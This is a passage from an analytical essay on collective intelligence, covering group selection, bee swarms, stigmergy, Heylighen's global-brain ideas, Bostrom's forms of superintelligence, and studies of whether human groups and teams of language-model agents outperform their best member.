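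The same difficulty applies to the grouse that V. C. Wynne-Edwards observed on the Scottish moors. Males that lost the contests for mates moved to the edge of the flock, ate less, and were the first to die when food was scarce. Wynne-Edwards concluded in 1962 that they were sacrificing themselves to keep the flock from outgrowing its food supply. But giving up may also be the best option for a beaten bird, because another fight could kill it and it may do better next year.

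The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson has a stronger defence of group selection. He accepts that selfish individuals do better within a group, but in his multilevel theory selection also works between groups, and the result depends on which effect is larger. An invented example shows how helpers can do worse than selfish members in every group and still increase overall.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, with 80 helpers in one and 20 in the other. An animal with no help has one offspring. Each helper gives up half an offspring but adds two to its group's total, spread evenly across the group. Helpers then fall from 80% to 76% of the first group and from 20% to 14% of the second. But the first group produces 220 young and the second only 130, so helpers rise from 50% to 53% of the total population. The overall share of helpers can't keep rising for long if the groups never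 mix, because selfish animals would gradually take over both. For it to keep rising, the groups have to mix and form again with helpers still clustered together, or helpful groups have to replace selfish ones.

Hamilton's rule leads to the same result. The average helper lives in a group where 68% are helpers, and the average selfish animal in one where 32% are. The difference, 0.36, is *r* in this example, since it measures how much more common helpers are around other helpers than around selfish animals. Multiplying it by the benefit of 2 gives 0.72, which is more than the cost of 0.5. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count costs and benefits, and Bloom didn't need to reject Hamilton's rule to argue that animals sacrifice something for their group. He does need evidence that groups in nature differ enough, and replace one another often enough, for the effect to outweigh selfishness,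 and the grouse don't provide it.

### Whether the loop needs group selection

The loop can run without group selection. The swarm in Soma and colleagues' model has no rivals, and it still finds the best site. Bloom's favourite comparisons support the same conclusion. In the immune system, the T cells that recognise an invader multiply while others die off, all within a single body. In an artificial neural network, training strengthens the connections that help to solve a problem, and the network doesn't have to outcompete another network.

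Group selection matters for explaining what a collective learns through the loop, because the loop spreads any behavior that benefits the member who does it, even if it harms the group. Suppose the payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 are the catches from three kinds of fishing net, and the net that catches the most also destroys the young fish. The shares change as before, and the village adopts the net that empties its lake.

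For the loop to serve the group, something has to connect each member's reward to the group's success. In a beehive, competition between hives has done this over millions of years, and a scout that exaggerated would lead her own sisters to a bad nest. In a company, rules and contracts are supposed to do it. In a conversation with Heylighen published as *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), Wilson argued more generally that a system adapts as a whole only if something selects its parts by their effect on the whole. Otherwise, each member may adapt well while the group ends up like the primate troops he mentions, where bullies have won and everyone else puts up with them.

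### How well the biology has held up

Real bee swarms don't work only by imitation. BlueSci (2020) reports that scouts who have danced for a losing site mostly stop dancing and rarely switch to the winner. Bees also use a "stop signal", a headbutt that discourages a dancer from advertising her site. Soma and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the stop signal, and that it also leaves out bees that commit to a site without following others. A real swarm therefore learns in a more complicated way, because it can weaken bad options as well as strengthen good ones.

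Bacteria are known to signal to each other and live in organised colonies. Bloom also claims that a colony invents solutions by redesigning its own genes. For this he relies almost entirely on Ben-Jacob, partly on what Ben-Jacob told him personally. The main evidence is an experiment in which Ben-Jacob took bacteria that could swim in liquid but couldn't move on agar, a jelly, and put them on agar without food. The colony became able to spread. But a colony contains a vast number of cells, and ordinary random mutation could have given a few of them the ability to move. Their descendants would then have taken over. Starvation may also raise the rate of mutations of every kind, most of them useless. To show that the colony designed its solution, Ben-Jacob would have had to show that when helpful mutations were needed, they appeared more often than other mutations did.

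Bloom also mistakenly claims that Gödel's theorem implies that a computer can't design another with greater powers than its own. He concludes that bacteria facing a disaster must join together to go beyond their individual limits. The theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. Given enough time, a very simple program can generate every possible program, including much more sophisticated ones.

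Telepolis' *Networking in Paleontology's "Dark Ages"* opens with Ben-Jacob's proposal of "cooperative evolution" as an alternative to Darwinism. Few biologists would accept that proposal, but Bloom's first four elements don't require it. Random mutation works as a diversity generator, and feeding the successes while starving the failures is a Darwinian process.

### Heylighen's network

Heylighen distinguishes two ways for a large population to coordinate. In the first, a member leaves a message where anyone can find it, as people do when they edit Wikipedia. The body does this with hormones, which enter the blood and affect any cell that has the right receptor. In the second, a member sends a message to particular others, as neurons do and as people do by email.

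The first kind is stigmergy, or coordination through traces. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, credits the concept to the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who proposed it in 1959 to explain how insects coordinate their work without a plan. Termites begin by dropping bits of mud here and there. The mud carries a scent that attracts more termites, so they tend to add mud where there is already a lot. The highest piles grow fastest, and the colony builds a mound that can be several metres high, though no termite knows its shape.

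Ants leave a scent on the ground as they walk, and an ant that finds food strengthens the trail on its way home. The trail records where the food was and directs the next ant there. Heylighen points out in *Stigmergy* that no ant calculates distances or compares routes. The best routes become the most strongly marked because more ants return along them.

Heylighen illustrates what can go wrong without this with a joke about two men in a park, one digging holes and the other filling them in. A passer-by asks why, and is told that the man who plants the trees hasn't turned up that day. The men are following a plan, but if the second had looked at the empty hole, he would have known what to do next.

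Stigmergy has weaknesses that Heylighen treats more lightly. Ants tend to follow the strongest trail, so they can keep going to a mediocre food source found early even after one of them has found a better one. Traces can also mislead, and although ants in a colony have little reason to lay false trails for each other, people vandalise encyclopaedias and write fake reviews. Wikipedia copes because other people can undo the damage, but this depends on readers who want it to be accurate and can tell when it isn't.

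The second kind of coordination depends on who is connected to whom. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed a version of the web whose links would change with use, much as a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together. If many readers went from a page about ants to one about insects and then to one about termites, the software would strengthen both links and eventually add a direct one from ants to termites, saving later readers a step. Heylighen thinks this also removes the temptation to freeload, because readers improve the web just by looking things up for themselves, with no extra work.

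He later theorized that the links carry challenges, which *Challenge Propagation* defines as anything that prompts an agent to act. The paper also describes how a network can deal with challenges too complex for one agent. According to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, the network learns by strengthening the link between two agents whenever a challenge sent along it brings a benefit.

Suppose a woman has a persistent rash. Her family doctor rules out the common causes and refers her to a skin specialist, who suspects something at her workplace and asks a chemist to test the cleaning products. The chemist finds the cause. None of them could have solved the problem alone, and the doctor didn't need to know the chemist existed. Next time, the specialist will think of the chemist sooner, and after several such cases the doctor may go to the chemist directly.

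In this respect Heylighen's network can do more than Bloom's loop, which spreads the best existing strategy until nearly everybody uses it. The network preserves the differences between the doctor and the chemist and learns which problems to send to each, so it can solve more kinds of problem than either could alone. It will still fail if nobody recognises that a problem is beyond them, or if people pass on difficult problems mainly to get rid of them.

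### The metasystem transition

Heylighen believes that these networks are part of a metasystem transition, the appearance of a new level of control over units that used to act separately. The standard example is the origin of animals from single cells. A cell in a human body still feeds itself and responds to its surroundings, but signals from the rest of the body control when it divides. Valentin Turchin, the Russian-American computer scientist who introduced the term in 1977, predicted that people would one day connect their nervous systems directly and form a "superbeing".

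More connections don't cause such a transition by themselves. A cooperative group also has to deal with free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing. Cancer develops when a body fails to do this. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested in 1995 that culture could solve the problem for people. In groups whose members imitate one another, the majority pressures everyone else to follow its rules, and a lone free rider is in the smallest possible minority. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the others.

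The idea of group selection has therefore returned, now applied to cultures, where it is more plausible than among the grouse. Imitation makes the members of a group alike while leaving groups different from each other, which is what helpers needed in the example of the two groups. These differences can survive migration, because a migrant brings her genes with her but may adopt the local customs. However, pressure to conform supports whatever the majority already does, so in an office where most people take bribes, it works against the honest clerk.

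Another problem is that if all of humanity became one group, the competition with rival groups that was supposed to keep it cooperative would stop. Bloom's partial answer, according to Wampler, is that humanity's next tournament is against bacteria, which have had a worldwide network of their own for billions of years. But epidemics put pressure on a divided humanity too, and it is hard to see what anyone would learn from losing to one.

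Heylighen gave a better answer when he told Wilson that a system can survive replacing an arrangement that isn't working, as Belgium does when it elects a new government. Wilson replied that in business most innovation comes from companies failing and new ones taking their place. Both processes happen, but a world with no competitor can only change in the way Heylighen describes. That also requires somebody to notice that the present arrangement is failing and to have the power to change it. The two men mostly agreed about this by the end of the conversation, and both wanted governments to try out policies and revise them.

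Heylighen is less clear about how far the transition has gone. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) argued that global society produces its own components and can therefore be seen as a living system. In 2011, after reviewing the evolutionary evidence, he wrote that "humanity cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism".

### Testing the comparison with a brain

Calling a network a brain is useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be false, as it has with bees. Neurons inhibit as well as excite one another, and each adds up many signals before it responds. In *Hive minded*, Borofsky, Zhou and colleagues compare this with how bees use headbutts as stop signals to control the number of foragers they recruit. The comparison suggests that a dancing bee should respond to the accumulation of headbutts, which researchers can test by counting them. A dancing bee doesn't usually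 stop at the first headbutt. According to BlueSci, she becomes more likely to stop as they accumulate.

The comparison predicts that links on the web will adjust to experience, so people will find answers with less effort. An ordinary hyperlink stays the same until somebody edits the page. Recommendation software does learn from its users, but what it learns depends on whether it strengthens links that people use or links that benefit them. A misleading headline, for example, can get many clicks without benefiting readers. Heylighen's design with Bollen rewards use, while his later model rewards benefit.

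The comparison between people and neurons is weakest for motives. The neurons in a brain share one body, die with it, and have no ambitions of their own. People belong to several networks at once, can leave them, and often want incompatible things. Lévy's objection to the anthill also applies, because he thought a collective should widen its members' view of the world, and neurons don't have one.

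Heylighen and Wilson also disagreed about whether anything brain-like exists yet on a global scale. Wilson thought that some nations, companies and religions coordinate well but that global coordination is rare, and he called the world's efforts against the pandemic "very feeble". Heylighen replied that the news reports failures and ignores the problems that people solve. He pointed to science, which has long been international, and to the long-term rise in life expectancy, wealth and education. Science is a good example, because a result in one country regularly changes what researchers do in another. The other improvements are weaker evidence, since many countries could grow richer at the same time without coordinating much.

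A neuron is also too small to play chess or choose a house by itself, so a brain that does either is more capable than any of its neurons. A person can do both alone, and so can many AI agents. A network of people or such agents could therefore resemble a brain in every respect that Heylighen describes and still do worse than its best member.

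## What it means for a group to be more intelligent than any member

When a group's members are already capable on their own, as people and AI agents are, "more intelligent than any member" can mean several things. Almost any committee would satisfy the weakest meaning, but a team of AI agents may be unable to satisfy the strongest.

### Four readings

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions alone. Ana gets questions 1 to 7 right, Ben gets 4 to 9 and Cal gets 1 to 5. Their scores are 7, 6 and 5, an average of 6.

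If the members vote, the majority is right on questions 1 to 7, so the group scores 7. That is higher than the average member's score but the same as Ana's.

The group has to score at least 8 to beat its best member. It could do this by listening to Ben on questions 8 and 9, where he is right but the others outvote him. A group that always recognised who was right would score 9, although it would only give answers that some member had already reached alone.

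Nobody gets question 10 right alone. Suppose the question is whether passengers on the evening train can catch the last bus. Ana knows when the train arrives and Ben knows when the bus leaves, but each guesses wrongly about the other time. If they talk, the group can work out the right answer.

In the strongest sense, a group is more intelligent than any member if it can do kinds of tasks that no member could do even with unlimited time. Answering the bus question doesn't qualify, because Ana could walk to the bus stop and read the timetable. A brain playing chess does qualify, because a single neuron couldn't learn to play however long it lived.

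AI teams often perform worse than their best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models left to organise themselves fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. But compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

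### One agent with a notebook

There is a simple argument against the strongest reading, the serial simulation argument. It claims that one agent could play all the members in turn, and it needs four premises:

1. Each member only ever responds to its own history, by reading it and choosing an action.
2. One agent can do what any member does if it has the same history in front of it.
3. A notebook can hold all the members' histories and messages.
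4. The result depends on the order of the steps and not on how fast they happen.

The agent turns to one member's page in the notebook, takes the step that member would have taken, writes down the result and moves to the next page. After going through all *n* members, it has reproduced one step of the whole group. One agent could therefore have done whatever the group did, but it would have needed *n* × *T* steps where the group took *T*.

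A single agent might take much longer to do a group's work. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes did in 28.7 hours what would take one agent about 3.3 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes a team whose 88 hours of work would take one agent about 100 years. These figures assume that every agent was busy throughout, and they leave out the time a single agent would spend switching between tasks.

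An agent that plays the members of a team one at a time doesn't need to hold all the team's records in working memory. A large team's records far exceed what a model can take in at once, but the members had the same limit and each worked with no more than its own history in view. The agent does need a well-organised notebook, just as the team needed a well-organised database.

The agent also has to keep each member's private information out of the other roles it plays. The software that runs the agent can do this by removing one role's history before loading the next, whereas a person playing both sides of a card game can't forget the other hand. Keeping all the roles in a single history takes less computation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) explains that roles running on the same model can reuse its stored intermediate calculations for text it has already processed.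 But a role that is supposed to review the work independently has then already seen how the others produced it.

Information from outside the group is harder for a single agent to replace. If one agent can read a hospital's records and another can read an insurer's, neither could answer a question that needs both, however long it worked alone. Giving one agent access to both sets of records would remove the group's advantage, so that advantage has little to do with intelligence.

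Differing skills are a more serious problem for the argument. If all the members are copies of the same model, one agent can do what any of them does, but a weak model can't produce a strong model's next step just by reading the same history. The weak model could in principle do the strong model's arithmetic in the notebook, but a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation per second, a single token would take more than 6,000 years.

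The premise about speed fails whenever a task has a deadline or must be done in several places at the same time. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it's finished next month, and one guard can't watch two distant doors at once, however long his shift. A group can do such tasks even when no member can do them alone, and even if its members are identical.

The notebook argument also proves too much. A clerk who knows nothing about chess could work through a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper and, given enough time, beat the world champion. By the same argument, the clerk is as good at chess as the program. Most people would say that the skill is in the instructions and the clerk merely carries them out. An agent that plays the roles of 1,000 members is in a similar position, because it follows the group's division of labour and its rules for checking work. If it does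 better this way than by its own methods, the organisation has contributed to the result, even though a single agent did all the work.

The strongest reading therefore doesn't apply to copies of one capable model, at least if following the group's instructions counts as something a member could do. It does apply to neurons and ants, which can't keep notebooks or follow arbitrary instructions, and in practice to groups whose members differ enough in skill or access. If members are judged by what they achieve with their own methods in a fixed time, a group of any kind might still beat its best member, or be right where no member would be, but only tests can establish whether it does.

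### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to be far more intelligent than people, which he called speed, collective and quality superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes the first as a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the second as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "across many very general domains" greatly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this last form to the difference between humans and other animals. Speed alone would not remove that difference, since a dog that thought a thousand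 times faster would still not understand algebra.

The serial simulation argument treats a collective as doing a slower agent's work in parallel, which suggests that the number of members and their speed are roughly interchangeable. Katja Grace, in her 2014 reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, thought that speed was at least as good as numbers. A collective has to split its task into parts that members can do at the same time, it spends effort on communication, and it can't finish an indivisible piece of work any sooner. In her example, someone working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

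Grace answered the objection that groups contain a variety of knowledge and approaches by saying that one fast system could use different approaches at different times. It could if it were able to change its approach, though people who are stuck on a problem often keep trying much the same thing. Her comparison also assumes that a fast enough individual is available, but developers can run 1,000 copies of a model far more easily than they can make one copy run 1,000 times faster.

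Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so the three share the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks they are good at now. For instance, a large collective of ordinary AI researchers might design a model that was cleverer than any of them. The group would then have created an intelligence that its members lack, but that intelligence would belong to a new individual and not to the group.

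### What counts as one member

These comparisons depend on what counts as a member. If the model were the member, the Fermat team couldn't outdo it, because the model did everything the team did. It is more useful to count each agent with its own history as a separate member, because we can then ask whether 1,000 agents did better together than one would have done alone. This also matches how people count identical twins. But copies of one model don't bring different skills to a group, so any advantage has to come from their different reading and roles, from chance, or from doing more work in the same time.

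It is also hard to compare a group with its best member when a lead agent creates the other members. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes an agent that faces a hard problem, starts copies of itself, gives them different subtasks and combines their results. A copy that gets stuck can start a group of its own, which disappears once it has solved the problem. Each copy has its own history and so counts as a member, but the lead may use it much as a person uses a calculator. If creating helpers counts as one of the lead's own abilities, the lead can do everything the group can, and the group can never beat its best member. A fair test therefore has to forbid the lead from creating helpers when it works alone.

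Something like a group may also exist inside a single agent. Reasoning models are language models that learn, through rewards for correct answers, to write out their thinking before they reply. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems and used another model to classify the text they produced. After adjusting for text length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask questions and answer them, and about 21 points more likely to switch perspective.

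To test whether this helped, Kim, Lai and colleagues found a feature in a smaller model that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it fell to 23.8% when they weakened the feature instead. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its answers more often, which may explain some of the gain.

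The training experiments support the same conclusion. A small model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question and contradict itself, and by the 120th training step it was calling itself "we". In another test, the researchers first trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that correctly solved the same problems. After 150 steps of further training, one model first trained on dialogues solved about 40% of the puzzles, while the version first trained on monologues solved about 18%.

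This is good evidence that arguing with itself can help a model, but weaker evidence that the model contains several thinkers. The classifying model was fairly good at separating the speakers in transcripts of human debates, but those debates had several speakers, so its accuracy there doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning does too. A mathematician who writes "wait, that can't be right" in her notes is still one person. All the voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning share one history and one set of parameters, so by the count used here they belong to one agent. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, less cautiously call it a "community conversation".

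The study also cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who proposed in *The Society of Mind* that a mind is made up of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. If he was right, every human mind can do things that none of its members can. But Minsky's processes are more like neurons than like the voices in a reasoning model, since the whole model produces each voice. According to the study, a single agent can already get some of the benefit of a debate by having one with itself, which makes it harder for a group of agents to outperform it.

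### Whether general intelligence could appear first in a group

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence doesn't require a single general mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating or designing a part. He pictures the possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. Software represents tasks and services as lists of numbers and matches each new task to the closest services. If a task falls in a gap between tiles, other services develop a system to fill it. Drexler considers the collection general because of this last ability, and writes in his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

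Drexler's proposal is the best case for the strongest reading, because a system that can only translate can't do the work of all the others, even with a notebook. But the members of AI groups turned out to be less narrow. One language model can now translate, write code and plan experiments, so it could do many of the jobs that Drexler gave to separate services. Specialised systems may still be cheaper or better at their own jobs, but general ability is no longer found only in the group.

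*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a later version of the idea. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that a network of agents might reach this level before any single agent does, by sending each task to whichever agent has the right skills or tools. In the paper's example, a lead agent prepares a financial report by having one agent search for news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third write code to analyse them. None of these agents could produce the report alone, but they differ mainly in their tools, and a single capable agent with all three tools might be able to.

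The hypothesis also relied on the weaknesses of individual models. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Groups of better models may improve too, so the hypothesis could still be right, but it is now less obvious that a group would get there before a single model.

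The argument from cost gives the hypothesis firmer support. A business rarely needs the strongest model for every job, so there will be demand for cheap specialists and for software that chooses between them. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could build up gradually in such a network or appear suddenly when someone finds a better way to assign tasks. They would say the network had general ability if it routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across enough different fields. They also allow a weaker form in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, but if the people do the hardest thinking, it would be odd to credit the AI systems with the result.

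Evans and colleagues go further and call the idea of a single, godlike AI "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, including language, writing and bureaucracy. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and conclude that the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. But his ignorance doesn't show this, since a clerk in a badly run office may not understand its purpose either. A better reason would be that the system fed a city, which the scribe couldn't have done alone in the time available.

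The historical argument has a bigger weakness. People couldn't enlarge their own brains, so cooperation was one of the few ways they could become more capable, but AI developers can also build larger models and train them better. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa nevertheless argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. That could be true even if one agent with enough time could do the same work.

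Sceptics doubt that adding members helps much. A commenter on Grace's notes estimated that significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists probably grew. He concluded that science can't absorb most of what its members produce, and that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. Other readers replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One of them worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, where the first prize-winning experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires. Within years, a publishable experiment required stacking large, clean sheets of different materials without letting the graphene layers touch. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. A steady rate of discovery fits both explanations, because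 it doesn't show how many of the later, harder discoveries a smaller scientific community would have made.

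## How a group's intelligence is measured

One measure of a group's intelligence is modelled on intelligence tests for individuals. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and psychologists treat this correlation as a sign of general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether the same is true of groups.

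### A general factor in human groups

The study had 699 participants. In the first part, the researchers tested each person's own intelligence and then assigned people at random to 40 groups of three. Each group spent up to five hours on varied tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Finally, each group played checkers against a computer.

Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because with five tasks the first factor would account for at least 20% even if the tasks had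 nothing in common, and about 42% if every pair of tasks correlated at 0.28. A second part of the research, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave a similar figure of 44%.

More importantly, the factor could predict how well a group did on a new task. A group's score on the factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The members' average intelligence correlated with that result at only 0.18, and the cleverest member's intelligence at 0.13. Both of these weaker correlations could be due to chance. Across both parts of the study, the factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence (0.15) and the cleverest member's intelligence (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

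*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together predicted it best, and Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, described this as about twice as important as individual skill. The factor may have more than one component, though. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found that a model with three factors arranged in a hierarchy fitted well. They interpret the three as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

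### The dispute over the factor

The psychologists Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson think the evidence is too weak to show that the factor exists. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), they re-examined six earlier samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants hadn't tried very hard. A group that doesn't try will do badly at everything, which makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together even if no general ability connects them. Credé told the World Economic Forum (*We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork*, 2017) that a team's success depends on too many things, such as leadership and communication, for one general factor to predict it. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), Woolley, Kim and Malone replied that the critics had misread the correlations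 and that the data didn't support the low-effort explanation.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reported that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. Riedl and colleagues' larger analysis can't fully resolve this concern, because Woolley and one of her original co-authors also worked on it.

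Rowe and colleagues calculated that the factor explained about 30% of the variation in the average group task, well below the 50% that some statisticians ask for. But the same analysis of an ordinary intelligence test also gave 30%, so that threshold would rule out a lot of individual testing too. Across eight samples, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on a new task. The members' average intelligence correlated with it at only 0.06, but earlier reviews of group performance had put this figure at about 0.28. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably. Some groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but it is much less certain that this has little to do with how intelligent their members are.

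Even a perfectly reliable factor wouldn't show that a group is more intelligent than its members, because it compares groups only with other groups. Suppose every group scored ten points below its best member on every task. The correlations between tasks, and therefore the factor, would be the same as if every group had scored ten points above.

### Why one agent is too easy to beat

Giving a single AI agent the same problems as a team can show whether the team does better, but not whether communication is the reason. The team also uses more computation, which improves results even if the agents never communicate.

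Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem, and 20 copies try it separately. Each copy fails with probability 0.95, so all of them fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is called pass@*n*:

pass@*n* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as a proof checker, these 20 copies succeed nearly 13 times as often as one agent, even without working together.

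Real problems differ in difficulty, so we need a separate *p* for each one and then have to average the results. If the agent has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average chance is still 5%, but pass@20 falls to about 0.44, because extra attempts don't help with problems it can't solve.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio, Γ, to correct for computation. Γ is the team's performance divided by the best that a single agent can achieve with the same resources, and only a result above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration. The single agent's best is difficult to find. If researchers spend months on the team and an afternoon on the single agent, Γ will be biased towards the team.

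### The equal-budget ladder

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compare a group with independent copies of its own members, at three levels of difficulty. They call the test the equal-budget ladder, and it works as follows:

1. The group solves a set of problems, and the researchers count the tokens it generates.
2. They divide this by the average number of tokens that one agent generates when working alone. If the group generates 60,000 and a lone agent 10,000, the group's budget is worth six independent agents.
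3. They run independent agents on the same problems, giving each one the information that one member of the group had.
4. The group reaches level 1 if it beats one of these agents, level 2 if it beats the majority vote of as many agents as its budget would pay for, and level 3 if it beats their pass@*n*. Each win has to be too large to put down to chance.

Level 3 is hard to reach because no method of choosing among independent answers can do better than pass@*n*, the share of problems on which at least one agent is right. Suppose a judge reads all six answers and picks one. If all six are wrong, the judge's choice is wrong too. The same limit applies to votes, confidence ratings and every other method of selection. It doesn't apply to a method that combines parts of the answers into a new one, but that is already a kind of collaboration.

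A group that falls short of level 3 may still be useful, because pass@*n* assumes a judge who never misses a correct answer, and such judges are rare outside fields like mathematics and programming.

### Shared and split information

He and colleagues mostly tested Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. All the members of a group ran on the same model.

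When every member could see the whole problem, working together didn't help. The researchers tried debate, a shared message board and a coordinator with helpers on six sets of problems, including science questions, software repairs and algebra proofs. None clearly beat a majority vote at the same cost, and on software repairs the coordinator's team scored 36 percentage points below the vote. Groups of four using a stronger, 27-billion-parameter model scored about 90% on the science questions, which wasn't clearly better than a single agent. The messages mostly repeated information the receiving agent already had. Only one arrangement beat the vote on several sets of problems. It used a 27-billion-parameter reviewer to choose among smaller agents' answers, so its advantage may have come from the stronger model.

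The results were very different when each member knew something that the others didn't. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four friends are choosing between two holiday cottages. They all know that the first is cheap and close to the sea. One friend also knows that its roof leaks, and another knows that its road is closed. The other two each know something good about the second cottage. Alone, each friend would choose the first cottage, but together they know enough to choose the second.

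He and colleagues used 65 decisions of this kind from a test called HiddenBench. In each one, the shared facts point to a wrong option, and the private facts together point to the right one. These are the results for four agents running the 27-billion-parameter model:

| How the agents communicate | Accuracy | Budget in independent agents | Pass@*n* at that budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared message board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% | 2 |
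| Two rounds of debate | 69% | 8.8 | 70% | 2 |
| Three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% | 3 |
| Everyone sees all the facts, with comments | 88% | 7.9 | 69% | 3 |
| Members forward only their own facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% | 3 |

The agents did best when they shared facts without adding opinions. In debates, they shared conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and the others adopted them without learning the missing facts. Comments could do harm even when every agent had all the facts, and in one case an argument misled an agent that could see everything it needed.

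These groups produced correct answers that none of their members would have reached alone, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than a well-informed individual. A single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94%, almost the same as the best groups. Most of the groups' advantage therefore came from having more information, as with the hospital and the insurer in the previous section. Pass@*n* was also unusually easy to beat here, because the shared facts misled the independent agents. Six agents guessing at random among three options would have a pass@6 of about 91%. The ladder also counts only the tokens that agents write, not the ones they read in each other's messages.

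A related experiment spread the information over a collection of documents. Four agents could open any document, but each could take only 12 actions, which wasn't enough to read everything relevant. Agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents and answered only 20% of the questions correctly. When the researchers had three agents read different documents and a fourth combine their findings, accuracy rose to 93%. However, the researchers had kept only questions that a lone agent with 12 actions usually failed, so one agent with four times as many actions might have done just as well.

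### How identical agents formed hubs

He and colleagues also limited communication to see whether agents would organise themselves. On the HiddenBench tasks, each of four identical agents could read only one message, but it could give this right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent received enough of these rights to read all the facts. It then acted as a hub and posted an analysis for the others. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%, and adding a round of planning beforehand raised it to 82%.

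The agents formed a hub without being told to, though the rules made it possible and left few other ways to bring the facts together. When the researchers capped the number of rights one agent could hold, so that no single hub could form, the agents passed facts along in relays.

The groups used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, many of them on negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub, so they stayed at level 2. The researchers then had the same model write instructions for its own group, based on the rules alone. It described the same kind of hub, and groups that followed its instructions scored 88% with less than half the tokens and reached level 3. The model could therefore work out a good organisation by itself, and the group mainly lost time by having to agree on one.

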